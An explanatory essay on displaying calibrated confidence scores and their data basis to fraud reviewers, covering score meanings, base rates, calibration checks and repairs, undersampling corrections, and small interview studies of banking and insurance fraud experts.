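# Showing confidence scores in fraud detection so that users can choose which decisions to examine

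## How fraud systems score cases and send them to people

Fraud detection is the search for card payments, insurance claims or applications for public benefits in which somebody is trying to obtain money by deception. Banks, online shops, insurers and welfare agencies handle far more cases than their staff could read, so they use a statistical model to rank the cases by risk, and people review a fraction of them. These reviewers have different titles, such as fraud analyst at a shop or bank and caseworker at a welfare agency.

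A reviewer may see only a label such as "flagged as fraud", or a number on a scale that the screen does not explain. When the queue is long and the reviewer cannot tell a reliable flag from a doubtful one, it is easiest to accept them all. One proposed remedy is to show beside each output how certain the system is and which past cases that certainty is based on, so that reviewers can spend their time on the doubtful outputs. Outside fraud detection, the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the British science academy, lists confidence estimates among the proposals for making risk tools in criminal justice easier to interpret, and describes a system for diagnosing eye disease that shows clinicians a percentage beside each diagnosis.

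### From a card payment to a decision

Suppose somebody orders a $400 camera from an online shop. The account is two days old, and the delivery address is in a different city from the card's billing address. Within milliseconds, the shop's fraud system turns the order into features, the measurable facts that a model takes as input. *Fraud scores explained*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, lists the usual ones: the amount and timing, the country that issued the card, the age of the account, whether the system has seen the device before, the location of the internet address, and how many attempts came in quick succession. Most of these are innocent on their own, since every new customer has a new account and people send presents to other cities.

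A model trained on past payments with known outcomes combines the features into a fraud score, which the system uses to rank cases by risk. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing the rules in such systems, describes the score as a number between 0 and 1 that is "typically" the probability of fraud given the features. Several commercial scores are not probabilities of this kind. Rules then turn the score into an action. One rule may accept every order that scores below 0.5, while another sends any order above a certain amount to a person or declines it. An order can trigger rules that contradict each other, so the rules also need to be ranked by priority.

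Without the extra rules, what remains is a pair of thresholds. A threshold is the score at which the system changes its action. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) writes the arrangement as follows, for a case with score $S$, a lower threshold $\lambda_L$ and an upper threshold $\lambda_H$:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{approve,} & S \le \lambda_L \\ \text{review,} & \lambda_L < S < \lambda_H \\ \text{block,} & S \ge \lambda_H \end{cases}$$

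The system automatically approves payments whose fraud score $S$ is at or below $\lambda_L$ and blocks those that score at or above $\lambda_H$. The error rate among approved payments is $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S \le \lambda_L)$, the share that are fraudulent, where $Y = 1$ means fraud and $Y = 0$ means a legitimate payment. Among blocked payments, it is $\Pr(Y = 0 \mid S \ge \lambda_H)$, the share that are legitimate. The organisation sets a separate limit on each error rate. Payments that score between the two thresholds form the review band and go to people.

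What happens to an alert depends a good deal on staffing. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail-banking process in which specialists work through the alerts and may contact the account owner to ask about the transaction. When the specialists run out of capacity, the bank drops the remaining alerts or sometimes moves them to a backlog. Some selection among alerts therefore happens whether or not a score guides it.

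A benefit or insurance claim goes through the same steps more slowly. A payment analyst has a minute to review a case, but a caseworker may have days or weeks and can ask for payslips, medical reports or an interview. A mistaken flag also does more harm. A shopper whose card fails can often use another one, but a wrongly suspected claimant can lose the income they live on, or face a demand for repayment and a criminal investigation. The public also seems to view the two uses differently. The Payments Association's *Opening the black box* cites a survey of more than 1,000 people by the accounting firm EY, in which 63% were comfortable with AI in fraud protection and detection, and 31% with AI that evaluates claims and automates decisions.

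### The review band at one online merchant

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the review band at a large, unnamed online merchant. The merchant's production model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it scored payments from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approved payments that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and automatically rejected those that scored 617 or higher (3.2%). This left about one payment in seven in the band for people to review. The merchant's own rules also sent people some payments from outside the band, amounting to 6.2% of transactions.

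For each payment in the band, an analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the IP address, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a more senior reviewer, who at this merchant usually does further research or calls the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that the senior reviewer reaches the right answer in ten minutes. The junior analysts took about a minute to decide.

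Only 15% of the payments in the band were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved every one would be right 85% of the time but catch no fraud. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide, and the cost of each mistake has to be considered too. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated those costs from the merchant's data and from talks with the analysts. They put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the payment, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and risks penalties from card processors and more fraud later. A wrongly rejected customer has a 50% chance of giving up on the purchase and a 10% chance of leaving for good, which would lose the merchant future business worth three times the payment. The expected loss is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.8$ times the value of the payment. These figures are rough (the 50% is an assumption), but by these estimates a missed fraud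 costs nearly four times as much as a false rejection.

### Fraud score, fraud probability and confidence

A reviewer's screen can show three different numbers without distinguishing them. The fraud score ranks cases. The fraud probability is the estimated chance that a case is fraudulent. Confidence is the estimated chance that the system's output for the case is correct, whatever that output is.

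Some providers define the fraud score as a probability. According to *Overall risk score*, MaxMind's documentation for its online transaction scoring service, a score of 20.00 means a 20% chance of fraud. The payment provider Worldline defines its score the same way. Others, such as Stripe, use their own scale. Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99 and, according to its *Transaction risk prevention*, by default treats a payment as elevated risk from 65 and as high risk from 75, where the system blocks it. Stripe does not state what probability of fraud these cut-offs represent. It also deliberately alters the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform.

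Scores from Amazon Fraud Detector, a service that Amazon closed to new customers in November 2025, have yet another meaning. AWS's *Model scores* gives an estimated false positive rate of 2% for a score of 900 out of 1000 on the models for online and transaction fraud. This is the share of legitimate payments that a threshold at that score would wrongly flag. It is not the share of flagged payments that are legitimate, so a payment scoring above 900 is not necessarily 98% likely to be fraud.

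The reason is the base rate, the share of cases in a given stream that are fraudulent. Take 100,000 payments with a base rate of 0.1%, so that 100 are fraudulent and 99,900 are legitimate. If 2% of the legitimate payments score 900 or more, that is 1,998 payments. Even if all 100 frauds also score that high, fewer than 5% of the 2,098 payments above the threshold are fraud. Real base rates can be lower. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud at about 0.002% of the value of transactions in the European Economic Area in 2024, although that figure covers all kinds of payment and is a share of value, not of the number of payments as in the example.

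Suppose the system gives the camera order a fraud probability of 30%. Seven in ten such orders would be legitimate, but this one is still 300 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment in a stream with a base rate of 0.1%. Under the merchant's weights, approving it carries an expected loss of $0.3 \times 3 \times \$400 = \$360$, and rejecting it carries an expected loss of $0.7 \times 0.8 \times \$400 = \$224$. The two losses are equal at a fraud probability of about 21%, and above that, even outright rejection is cheaper than approval. Ten minutes of a senior analyst's time will very likely cost less than either, so flagging the order for review makes business sense even though the customer is probably honest.

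| Fraud probability | Compared with a base rate of 0.1% | More likely answer | Confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 times as high | legitimate | 97% |
| 30% | 300 times as high | legitimate | 70% |
| 85% | 850 times as high | fraud | 85% |

The case with a 3% chance of fraud is the easiest to misread. If the screen shows "flagged for review" with "97% confident" underneath, a reviewer may well take the figure as near-proof of fraud. But if the model classified the payment as legitimate, the figure means there is only a 3% chance of fraud. The payment may still belong in the queue, because 3% is far above the usual rate of fraud. A percentage is safe to show only with the statement it applies to, as in "97% likely to be legitimate".

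MaxMind's *Set thresholds for risk scores* suggests a simple starting point of accepting transactions that score 5 or lower, rejecting those that score 50 or higher, and reviewing the rest. MaxMind reports that about 9% of its customers' transactions score 5 or more and about 3% score 50 or more, so people would review roughly 6%. Because the scores are probabilities of fraud, every payment sent for review is more likely honest than fraudulent.

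Reviewers may also take the score itself for a measure of confidence. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study at the same merchant, notes that users may think the model is sure when the score is near 0 or 1 and unsure when it is around 0.5. That reading works if the score is a probability, but otherwise it can be far off. Scores in the merchant's band, from 500 to 617 out of 1000, look like a 50 to 62% chance of fraud, but the actual share of fraud in the band was 15%.

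### What the confidence figure is supposed to do

A fraud system might show a case only as "flagged as fraud", or as "flagged as fraud: 85%, from 17 of 20 similar past cases". Because the output is "fraud", the confidence and the fraud probability are the same number. The words after the comma give the data basis, which is the number, kind and period of the past cases used to compute the percentage. This example leaves out the period, which a reviewer would have reason to ask for. The Royal Society notes that people who want to understand a system may wish to know which data it used, where the data came from and why somebody chose them. A data basis gives a small part of that information in one line.

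The first screen gives a reviewer no reason to question this flag more than the next one. From the second, the reviewer can expect about three in twenty flags of this kind to be wrong, and can compare this flag with one marked "55%, from 11 of 20". Under the proposal, a reviewer with time to examine only ten flags in a hundred properly would open the ten with the lowest confidence and let the others stand.

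This is difficult to apply to a workflow like the merchant's, because the thresholds have already sorted the cases. Apart from payments that the merchant's own rules pick out, staff see only the cases in the review band, where the model's scores were too unclear to decide automatically. A confidence figure helps there only if it separates cases within that band, where the differences are smallest. It can help more at a welfare agency that shows its staff every flag, strong and weak together.

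The proposal depends on two claims. One is that the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that the stated percentages match observed frequencies. For example, about 85% of all flags marked 85% should turn out to be fraud. Displaying a percentage does not make it calibrated, and 20 past cases are a weak basis for calibration.

The other claim is that people use the score to choose the right cases to examine. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the system's output, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. The merchant's analysts decided faster and escalated less once they saw the model's score, so seeing a score can change what reviewers do. It is unclear from this whether they spent the time they saved on the right cases. Suppose a caseworker has a hundred benefit claims, each with a perfectly calibrated fraud score of 85%. Fifteen of the claimants are honest. If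 the caseworker thinks 85% is high enough to let a flag stand, they will open none of the files, and those fifteen people will stay accused even though the score was accurate.

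## What fraud experts say they need from a confidence score

Researchers have relied mostly on asking fraud staff whether they want a confidence score and what they would do with one. The studies are small, often with three to five people from one bank or insurer. Most are about explanations of a model's output in general, with confidence as one item among several.

### Seven requirements from banking fraud experts

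The proposal appears most explicitly in two papers from a group at Dublin City University. For *Scenario-based requirements elicitation for user-centric explainable AI*, Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020) worked with experts in banking fraud to write scenarios, short accounts of how somebody does a job and what they need to know while doing it. The experts were about to start working with AI models, so they could describe their own reviews but had little experience of the software. The researchers then checked the scenarios against the literature on explainable AI and on visual tools for fraud detection to see whether they applied more widely.

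A follow-up paper, *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* (Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica, 2021), groups 13 expert tasks from this work into seven requirements for a decision support system. Three of the tasks fall under two requirements each.

| Requirement | Number of tasks | What the system should provide |
|---|---|---|
| System confidence and limitations | 2 | Predicted frauds ranked by probability, and the model's limits as measured on training and validation data |
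| Similarity and previous pattern matching | 3 | Similar and dissimilar cases for comparison |
| System interactivity | 2 | A view that experts can change while they compare cases or examine attributes |
| Relationships | 3 | Links between attributes, within one case and across several |
| Importance of attributes | 2 | The attributes the model relies on to classify cases |
| Inference path | 2 | The model's reasoning, as rules in language that fraud experts use |
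| Impact on specific decisions | 2 | The effect of each attribute on one particular classification |

Only the first requirement is about certainty. Most of the others are about reasons or cases to compare, although the number of tasks associated with a requirement doesn't show how much the experts cared about it.

The ranking in the first requirement covers only cases that the model predicts to be fraud. The requirement is compatible with experts starting at the top of the list, where the highest-confidence flags are, or at the bottom, where the lowest-confidence ones are.

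The model's "limitations" are its performance on training data and on validation data, which are past cases held back from training to test it. These figures would be the same for every flag, so they are much less specific than the data behind a single percentage. The requirement for similar cases is the closest match to "17 of 20 similar past cases".

Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica reviewed 177 papers on explanation methods to find displays that could meet the requirements. They matched two design features to the requirements about confidence and limitations. The first is to show prediction probabilities together with information on how well the model performs. The second is to show cases that the model misclassifies, including transactions constructed to cause errors, so that experts can learn where it is weak. From these features they derived their first design principle, that fraud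 experts should be able to see both the capabilities and the limitations of the AI.

Their reason is that experts might otherwise become overconfident and be misled by "blindly believing the AI is correct in every prediction". Yet the project began with the opposite complaint, that fraud experts lacked trust in AI predictions. A confidence score could help with both problems, but only if experts trust high-confidence predictions more and low-confidence ones less. If it raised their trust in every prediction, it would make overreliance worse.

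### Three interviews and a mock-up

Three fraud experts at the partner bank, each with at least three years of experience, then assessed the principles in one-hour interviews. They answered eight questions on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average for every question was between 2 and 2.67. Most of the questions were about the text of the principles, such as whether it was consistent and unambiguous and whether it described the experts' tasks precisely. One was about whether the experts could tell from the descriptions how the principles might support their work.

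Interviews like these are good evidence about vocabulary and workflow, because three people who review cases at the bank would probably have noticed if the researchers had misunderstood the process. But nobody reviewed a case with and without a confidence score, so the high ratings don't show whether the score leads to better decisions.

The experts' comments are more useful than their scores. They suggested that a fraud team could split its work, with one group filtering suspicious transactions and another analysing complex cases and new fraud schemes. A confidence score is supposed to support similar sorting. However, the expert who described how he would filter cases proposed using local feature importance, the attributes that mattered most to an individual prediction. The experts also liked the idea of plain-language rules, which they thought would help them decide faster whether a prediction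 was right or the AI was "thinking wrongly". Both comments suggest that they would judge a prediction by the reasons given for it.

Cirqueira and colleagues also built a mock-up of an interface that displayed the model's confidence alongside several kinds of explanation. The model was a random forest trained and tested on 7,653 transactions that ten of the bank's customers had made over three months. Its six features were the amount, the currency, the device, the receiver's identity, and the locations of the sender and receiver. The experts did not use a working version, but they said they would be interested in an interactive prototype.

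Instead, the researchers ran a simulation on eight transactions from five customers, for which the model's confidence ranged from 66% to 98%. For most of the explanations, they altered the features marked as important and measured how much change it took to flip the prediction. They counted an explanation as good if this took less change than altering features at random. They labelled the results "estimated user confidence", although no user took part. The simulation did not test the confidence figures, and eight transactions would be far too few to show whether predictions marked 66% are right about 66% of the time.

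For the transaction with 66% confidence, all the similar cases the system retrieved had the same label as the transaction itself. The transaction would look like the most doubtful of the eight based on its confidence score, but clear-cut based on the similar cases. A reviewer who saw both would need to know which to believe, and none of the eight interview questions dealt with this.

The mock-up's data also differed from a live stream of payments. Of the 7,653 transactions, 3,269 (43%) were suspicious. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-fraud system at a European retail bank that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which roughly 0.08% turn out to be fraudulent. The suspicious share in the mock-up's data is more than 500 times as high, and a confidence score that is accurate at one base rate can be badly wrong at another.

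### Explanations at a Dutch insurer

In discussing the danger of blind belief, Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica cite *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018), a case study of sick-leave insurance fraud at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had trained a model on about 40,000 policies, of which only 129 were labelled as fraud, and its fraud team saw only a prediction score for each policy. The company estimated that up to 5% of policies were fraudulent. At that rate, the data would contain about 2,000 fraudulent policies, most of them probably recorded as honest, and any percentage computed from those labels would reflect that error.

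Collaris and colleagues designed two dashboards to accompany the score. One listed a policy's features in order of importance and plotted how changing a feature's value would affect the score. The other reduced the model's behaviour around a single policy to a few decision rules. It also displayed the model's probability as a coloured block and showed how closely the rules matched the model.

Five fraud experts saw the results for the sick-leave data and were very positive. They preferred the dashboard with rules because they found its explanations clear and concise. The study does not report that any of them asked for more information about certainty.

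However, the researchers used three explanation techniques, and each picked out a different set of important features. Neither the fraud experts nor the insurer's data science teams questioned the explanations, "even when provoked". The experts also took the explanations for causes of fraud, when the model had only found correlations. Some of the material was obviously suspect. Missing values could be filled with a number such as 9999, which could produce a rule like "fraud if the sickness lasted less than 50 years".

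I take this to be the best evidence against relying on interviews alone.

 

Experts can find a display highly useful without noticing that its parts contradict each other. The rule dashboard already showed a probability and a measure of its own faithfulness, but neither seems to have made the experts doubt what they saw.

### Plain reasons and little time

More recent interviews also focused more on reasons than on certainty, partly because of how the researchers framed the questions. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. Fraud was only one of the uses they discussed. Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained the order. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions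 that a system had to meet before anything else mattered. Because confidence was not on the list, the rankings do not show whether investigators would want it.

Two participants found that SHAP, a common method that divides a model's score into a contribution from each feature, was not "intuitive enough" for users. One of them had shown SHAP plots for a credit model to a business team that was used to simpler statistics, and had to translate the plots by hand into categories such as "linear" and "inverse". Reviewers can also misread a percentage, even though it looks much simpler than a SHAP plot.

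Time was the other constraint. One participant told Evite and colleagues that financial crime investigators are expected to clear cases in one to three days. In that time, they have to combine AI alerts with transaction histories, social media information and the relevant laws, according to the conference poster *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making*. The poster criticizes existing visual tools for supporting isolated parts of this work and so adding another layer of information. Nguyen (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Anti-Money Laundering with Explainable AI (XAI) Visualization*, similarly finds that such tools tend to serve data analysts more than the people who make the decisions. A confidence score would also give investigators more to read, but it would be worth including if it let them skip some of the other material on cases where the system is reliable.

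### Similar past cases at Rabobank

The design closest to a confidence percentage shown with the data behind it comes from Rabobank, a large Dutch bank. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a dashboard that shows the model's confidence in an alert, a SHAP explanation, and a chart of similar past cases. Each past case is a point coloured by whether it was fraud, and more similar cases appear closer together. If many of the nearest points are false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

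Before involving any analysts, the researchers simulated a user who relied only on the chart. They assumed that this user's confidence that an alert is fraud would be

$$c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j / d_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1 / d_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of past cases on the chart, $y_j$ is 1 if case $j$ was fraud and 0 if it was not, and $d_j$ is its distance from the alert. Closer cases therefore count for more. Suppose 17 of 20 past cases were fraud. If all 20 are equally distant, $c$ is 85%. But if the three honest cases are at distance 1 and the 17 frauds at distance 4, $c$ is $4.25 / 7.25$, or about 59%. The line "17 of 20 similar past cases" would be true of both alerts.

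In the simulation, a user who took the distances into account was better at ranking real positives above false alarms than one who ignored them. This was true on all four datasets, including the bank's own fraud data. On the fraud data, the simulated user typically needed about 20 past cases to do better than the model's own confidence score. Results there were best when similarity was defined by SHAP values, so that two transactions counted as similar if the same features pushed their scores in the same direction. Whether these results apply to real users depends on people reading the chart as the formula assumes, which the simulation could not test.

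Because fraud schemes change, Weerts and colleagues also suggest showing how old each past case is or letting analysts filter cases by date. They recommend using a different colour for any past case in which nobody ever established whether money laundering took place.

Four Rabobank fraud analysts then tried the dashboard while thinking aloud, and rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average. Their comments indicated that the chart visualized intuitions they already had about which fraud detection rules to trust. The researchers therefore expect it to help most with unfamiliar cases, where analysts lack such intuitions. The rating covers the whole dashboard, so it does not show how useful the confidence score was apart from the similar cases.

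People may rely on a confidence score even when they have other evidence. In a companion study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), the same three researchers asked 102 undergraduates to judge whether a model was right to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students always saw the model's confidence, and on some tasks also a SHAP explanation. They were right 61% of the time with the explanation and 59% without it, not a significant difference. When groups of students later wrote about how they could have told right predictions from wrong ones, they mentioned the confidence score more often than anything except the facts of the case. The researchers found this potentially alarming because raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated.

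## When a stated percentage can be believed

Calibration is a claim about frequencies, so an organisation that keeps its past outputs and learns how the cases ended can check it by counting. A system's confidence is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that the system states. The left-hand side is the share of correct outputs among all those that carried the figure $c$. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that forecasts rain at 90% when only 70% of the days with that forecast turn out rainy. They note that many models are overconfident in this way unless somebody corrects them.

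Reviewers need fraud probabilities that are calibrated and that also differ from payment to payment. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a system that gives every payment a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but does not help reviewers choose which payments to examine.

### Checking the figures against outcomes

The usual check is a reliability table. An analyst sorts past outputs into bands by stated confidence and compares the average figure in each band with the share that proved correct. This invented table covers 1,000 outputs of "fraud":

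| Average stated confidence | Outputs | Actually fraud | Observed share | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 208 | 52% | 3 |
| 75% | 300 | 189 | 63% | 12 |
| 95% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 25 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. Here it is 12.3 points, but the gap varies by band. It is small at 55% and largest at 95%, and a busy reviewer would leave the 95% flags unexamined.

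The Brier score measures the error case by case. For $N$ cases with fraud probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate), it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A fraud probability of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the case is fraud and 0.81 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and a system can lower its score by giving percentages that more closely match actual fraud rates or by separating fraud from honest cases more sharply.

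Expected calibration error and the Brier score are both averages over all cases, which makes them nearly worthless when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The system gives 99,800 payments a fraud probability of 0.05%, and 50 of them are fraud, almost exactly as predicted. It flags the other 200 with a probability of 90%, but only 50 of them, or 25%, are fraud. The expected calibration error is about 0.13 percentage points. A vendor could truthfully report that figure even though the probability on every flagged payment was 65 points too high. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is about 0.0017. That is close to a perfect score of zero, but worse than the 0.0010 the system would have scored by giving every payment a probability of 0.1%.

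The remedy is to build the table from the cases that reach reviewers. For the online merchant described earlier, those are the payments in the review band, 15% of which were fraudulent.

### Repairing a score

If the table shows a consistent error, the organisation can leave the model alone and learn a translation from its scores to probabilities, using past cases that it held back from training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to those cases:

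$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, and $A$ and $B$ are the two numbers that best fit the known outcomes. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It orders the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the fraud rate falls as the score rises. If three groups of equal size, in order of rising score, have fraud rates of 10%, 30% and 20%, it merges the last two into one group at 25%. The result is a step function that assigns one percentage to each range of scores.

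Nizri and colleagues compared these methods on a neural network that predicted rain in Australia. The expected calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 3.8 with Platt scaling and 0.8 with isotonic regression. Accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 79.6% and 79.7%, and the Brier score improved from 0.153 to 0.147 and 0.142. On a second task, predicting whether borrowers would repay loans, the calibration error fell from 6.4 points to 2.5 and 0.6. In both tasks, recalibration brought the stated percentages much closer to the observed frequencies but did little to improve the model's predictions otherwise.

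Card fraud is much rarer than rain, though, and isotonic regression needs plenty of examples. *Beta Calibration*, a paper that proposes another method of this kind, warns that isotonic regression is prone to overfitting on smaller datasets, meaning that it fits accidents in the sample. Even a dataset of millions of payments can be small in this sense, because the top step of the staircase may be based on only a handful of confirmed frauds. Platt scaling works better with few examples because it fits only two numbers. But its curve has a fixed shape, which suits scores that follow a bell curve within each class, and *Beta Calibration* reports that the scores of many common classifiers are heavily skewed instead.

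### When the training data contain too much fraud

Undersampling, a routine step in training, causes a particularly large error in the stated percentages. Honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so developers often keep every fraudulent payment and discard most of the honest ones at random. The model then learns from data in which fraud is much more common than it really is, so it overstates the chance that a payment is fraudulent.

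Suppose that 121 past payments look like the camera order, and 10 of them were fraud, a rate of 8.3%. A developer who keeps all the fraudulent payments but only 1% of the honest ones will on average keep about one of the 111 honest payments in this group. Roughly 10 out of 11 such payments in the training data are then fraud, and the model correctly learns to output 90%.

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied how this step distorts a model's probabilities. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, as Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, show. Let $p$ be the true fraud probability and $\beta$ the share of legitimate cases that the developer keeps. Training on the reduced data turns $p$ into

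$$s = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1 - p)}$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s - s + 1}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$ and an output of 90%, the true probability is $0.009 / 0.109$, or about 8.3%. The distortion is severe over nearly the whole range:

| Model's output, with 1% of legitimate cases kept | True fraud probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 49.7% |
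| 99.9% | 90.9% |

The correction never changes the order of the cases. A bank that sends its investigators the 100 riskiest payments each day gets the same 100 with or without it, which is probably why the fault can last a long time without anybody complaining. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system of this type, where frauds make up about 0.2% of transactions. Each tree of a random forest is trained on all the frauds and an equal number of honest transactions. By the formula, an output of 90% from such a model would mean a fraud probability of about 1.8%. The difference does no harm while the output is only used to rank transactions, but seeing "90%" on screen would badly mislead an investigator.

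The formula gives correct probabilities only if three conditions hold. The developer must have discarded legitimate cases at random, because keeping the ones that most resemble fraud would distort the probabilities in a way the formula does not correct. The fraud rate in live use must match the rate in the data before undersampling. The model's output must also be an accurate probability for the undersampled data, which the formula cannot ensure.

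Platt scaling is another popular remedy, according to *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling*, a paper on the method's limitations. In principle it can make exactly the same correction, but only if developers give it the log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, instead of $s$. On that scale, undersampling shifts every output by the same amount, so adding $\ln \beta$ reverses the shift.

### Outcomes that are missing, late or out of date

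All these checks and repairs depend on the outcomes of past cases, which are unknown for most recent card payments. The system that Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe has three sources of outcomes. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards and record what they learn. Other cardholders dispute payments after reading their statements. Any other payment is counted as genuine once enough time, such as a month, has passed without a complaint.

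The investigators' cases are recent and reliable but a poor sample of the whole stream, because they were selected after the model gave them high scores. A percentage computed from these cases alone will exaggerate the risk of ordinary transactions. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard correction, importance weighting, which gives more influence to the training cases that most resemble the full stream. They report that it did not work well on investigators' labels.

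Counting undisputed payments as genuine produces an error in the other direction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 similar payments are fraudulent and the cardholders notice 80. The records would show a fraud rate of 8%, so a system that correctly stated 10% would look overconfident, and an analyst who adjusted it to match the records would make it less accurate. The problem is probably worse in public benefits, where there is no cardholder to report the loss and a false claim that nobody investigates can stay in the records as honest forever. Blocked payments also leave a gap in the records, since the shop often never learns whether the customer was genuine.

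Disputes also arrive late. An analyst who waits a month for them is checking last month's percentages, while one who doesn't wait will count recent frauds as honest payments and conclude that the risk has fallen. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues address this by training one model on recent investigated cases and another on older, more complete records, then averaging their probabilities with equal weight. This is a sensible way to decide which transactions to alert, which is what they designed it for. But the two models learn from populations with very different fraud rates, so the average need not match the frequency of fraud in either.

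Fraud also changes during the wait. Customers shop differently in the holidays, and fraudsters drop methods that stop working. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analysed more than 54 million card transactions from ten months and found that this kind of change, known as concept drift, seriously affected the stream. A calibration table from spring may therefore be inaccurate by autumn even if the model has not changed.

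The most dangerous case is a new scheme that imitates ordinary shopping, because a model can only judge a payment by the patterns it has learned. If a gang makes its orders look like those of thousands of honest customers, the system may give them a fraud probability of 1%, and so 99% confidence in "legitimate". That 99% would have been highly accurate across a huge number of past cases, but none of those cases involved the gang.

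### How much 20 past cases can show

A data basis helps with a different problem, the size of the sample. The lines "85%, from 17 of 20 similar past cases" and "85%, from 1,700 of 2,000" state the same percentage with very different support. A common way to express the difference is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

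If analysts computed 95% confidence intervals for many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an observed rate of 17 out of 20, the interval runs from 64.0% to 94.8%. For 1,700 out of 2,000, it runs from 83.4% to 86.5%.

So with the smaller sample, the share of wrong flags could be anywhere from about one in twenty to more than one in three. The smaller sample also makes comparisons between flags less reliable. For a flag marked "55%, from 11 of 20", the interval is 34% to 74%, which overlaps with the interval for 17 of 20. A reviewer still has some reason to open the 55% flag before the 85% flag, but less than the 30-point gap suggests.

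More data would narrow the interval by reducing what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty that more data can't remove is called aleatoric. With two million past cases, the rate might be known to be almost exactly 85%, but about 15 in every 100 such flags would still be wrong, because those honest cases look the same as the fraudulent ones in the system's data. Only new facts about an individual case, such as a payslip or the customer's answers on a call, can show whether it is fraud.

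A single percentage doesn't show whether a flag is uncertain because the evidence is ambiguous or because the model has little data on similar cases, and these call for different responses. If a 55% score is based on 2,000 cases, the reasons for the ambiguity are well understood, and a reviewer who only rereads the same screen is unlikely to do better than the model. If it is based on 20 cases, the claim may be of an unusual type, and an experienced caseworker could know more about it than the model does.

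The interval assumes that the past cases are a random sample of the kind of case now on the screen and that their outcomes were recorded correctly, so it does not account for drift or bad labels. With a large enough sample of last year's cases, a system can give a very narrow interval around a percentage that is wrong for this year's.

### Which past cases are similar?

Designers have to choose what counts as a "similar" case in a data basis. The simplest definition is past cases with nearly the same score, which makes the data basis one row of a reliability table. Another is the cases whose features are closest, such as orders of about $400 from new accounts with a distant delivery address. A strict definition leaves few cases and a wide interval, while a loose one gives a large sample of cases that may have little to do with the payment being judged. Designers can therefore get quite different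 percentages for the same payment without making a mistake.

Similar past cases are harder to choose in fraud detection because fraudsters try to resemble honest customers. *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats payments as links in a network of accounts and describes "deceptive neighbourhoods". A group of colluding accounts may pass money along a chain in which only a few transfers are fraudulent and most of the surrounding ones involve legitimate accounts. If the system looks up the nearest transfers, it finds mainly legitimate ones, and the line "1 of 20 similar past cases" reassures the reviewer even if the transfer being checked is fraudulent.

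They address this by learning prototypes, which are typical patterns of fraudulent and normal activity, and using them to decide how much each neighbouring transaction should count. Neighbours that carry information about fraud get more weight, and ordinary ones get less. They use only transactions up to the time of the one being assessed, since later ones wouldn't be available in real use. This should help against known forms of disguise, but the prototypes come from past fraud, so a new scheme may not resemble any of them.

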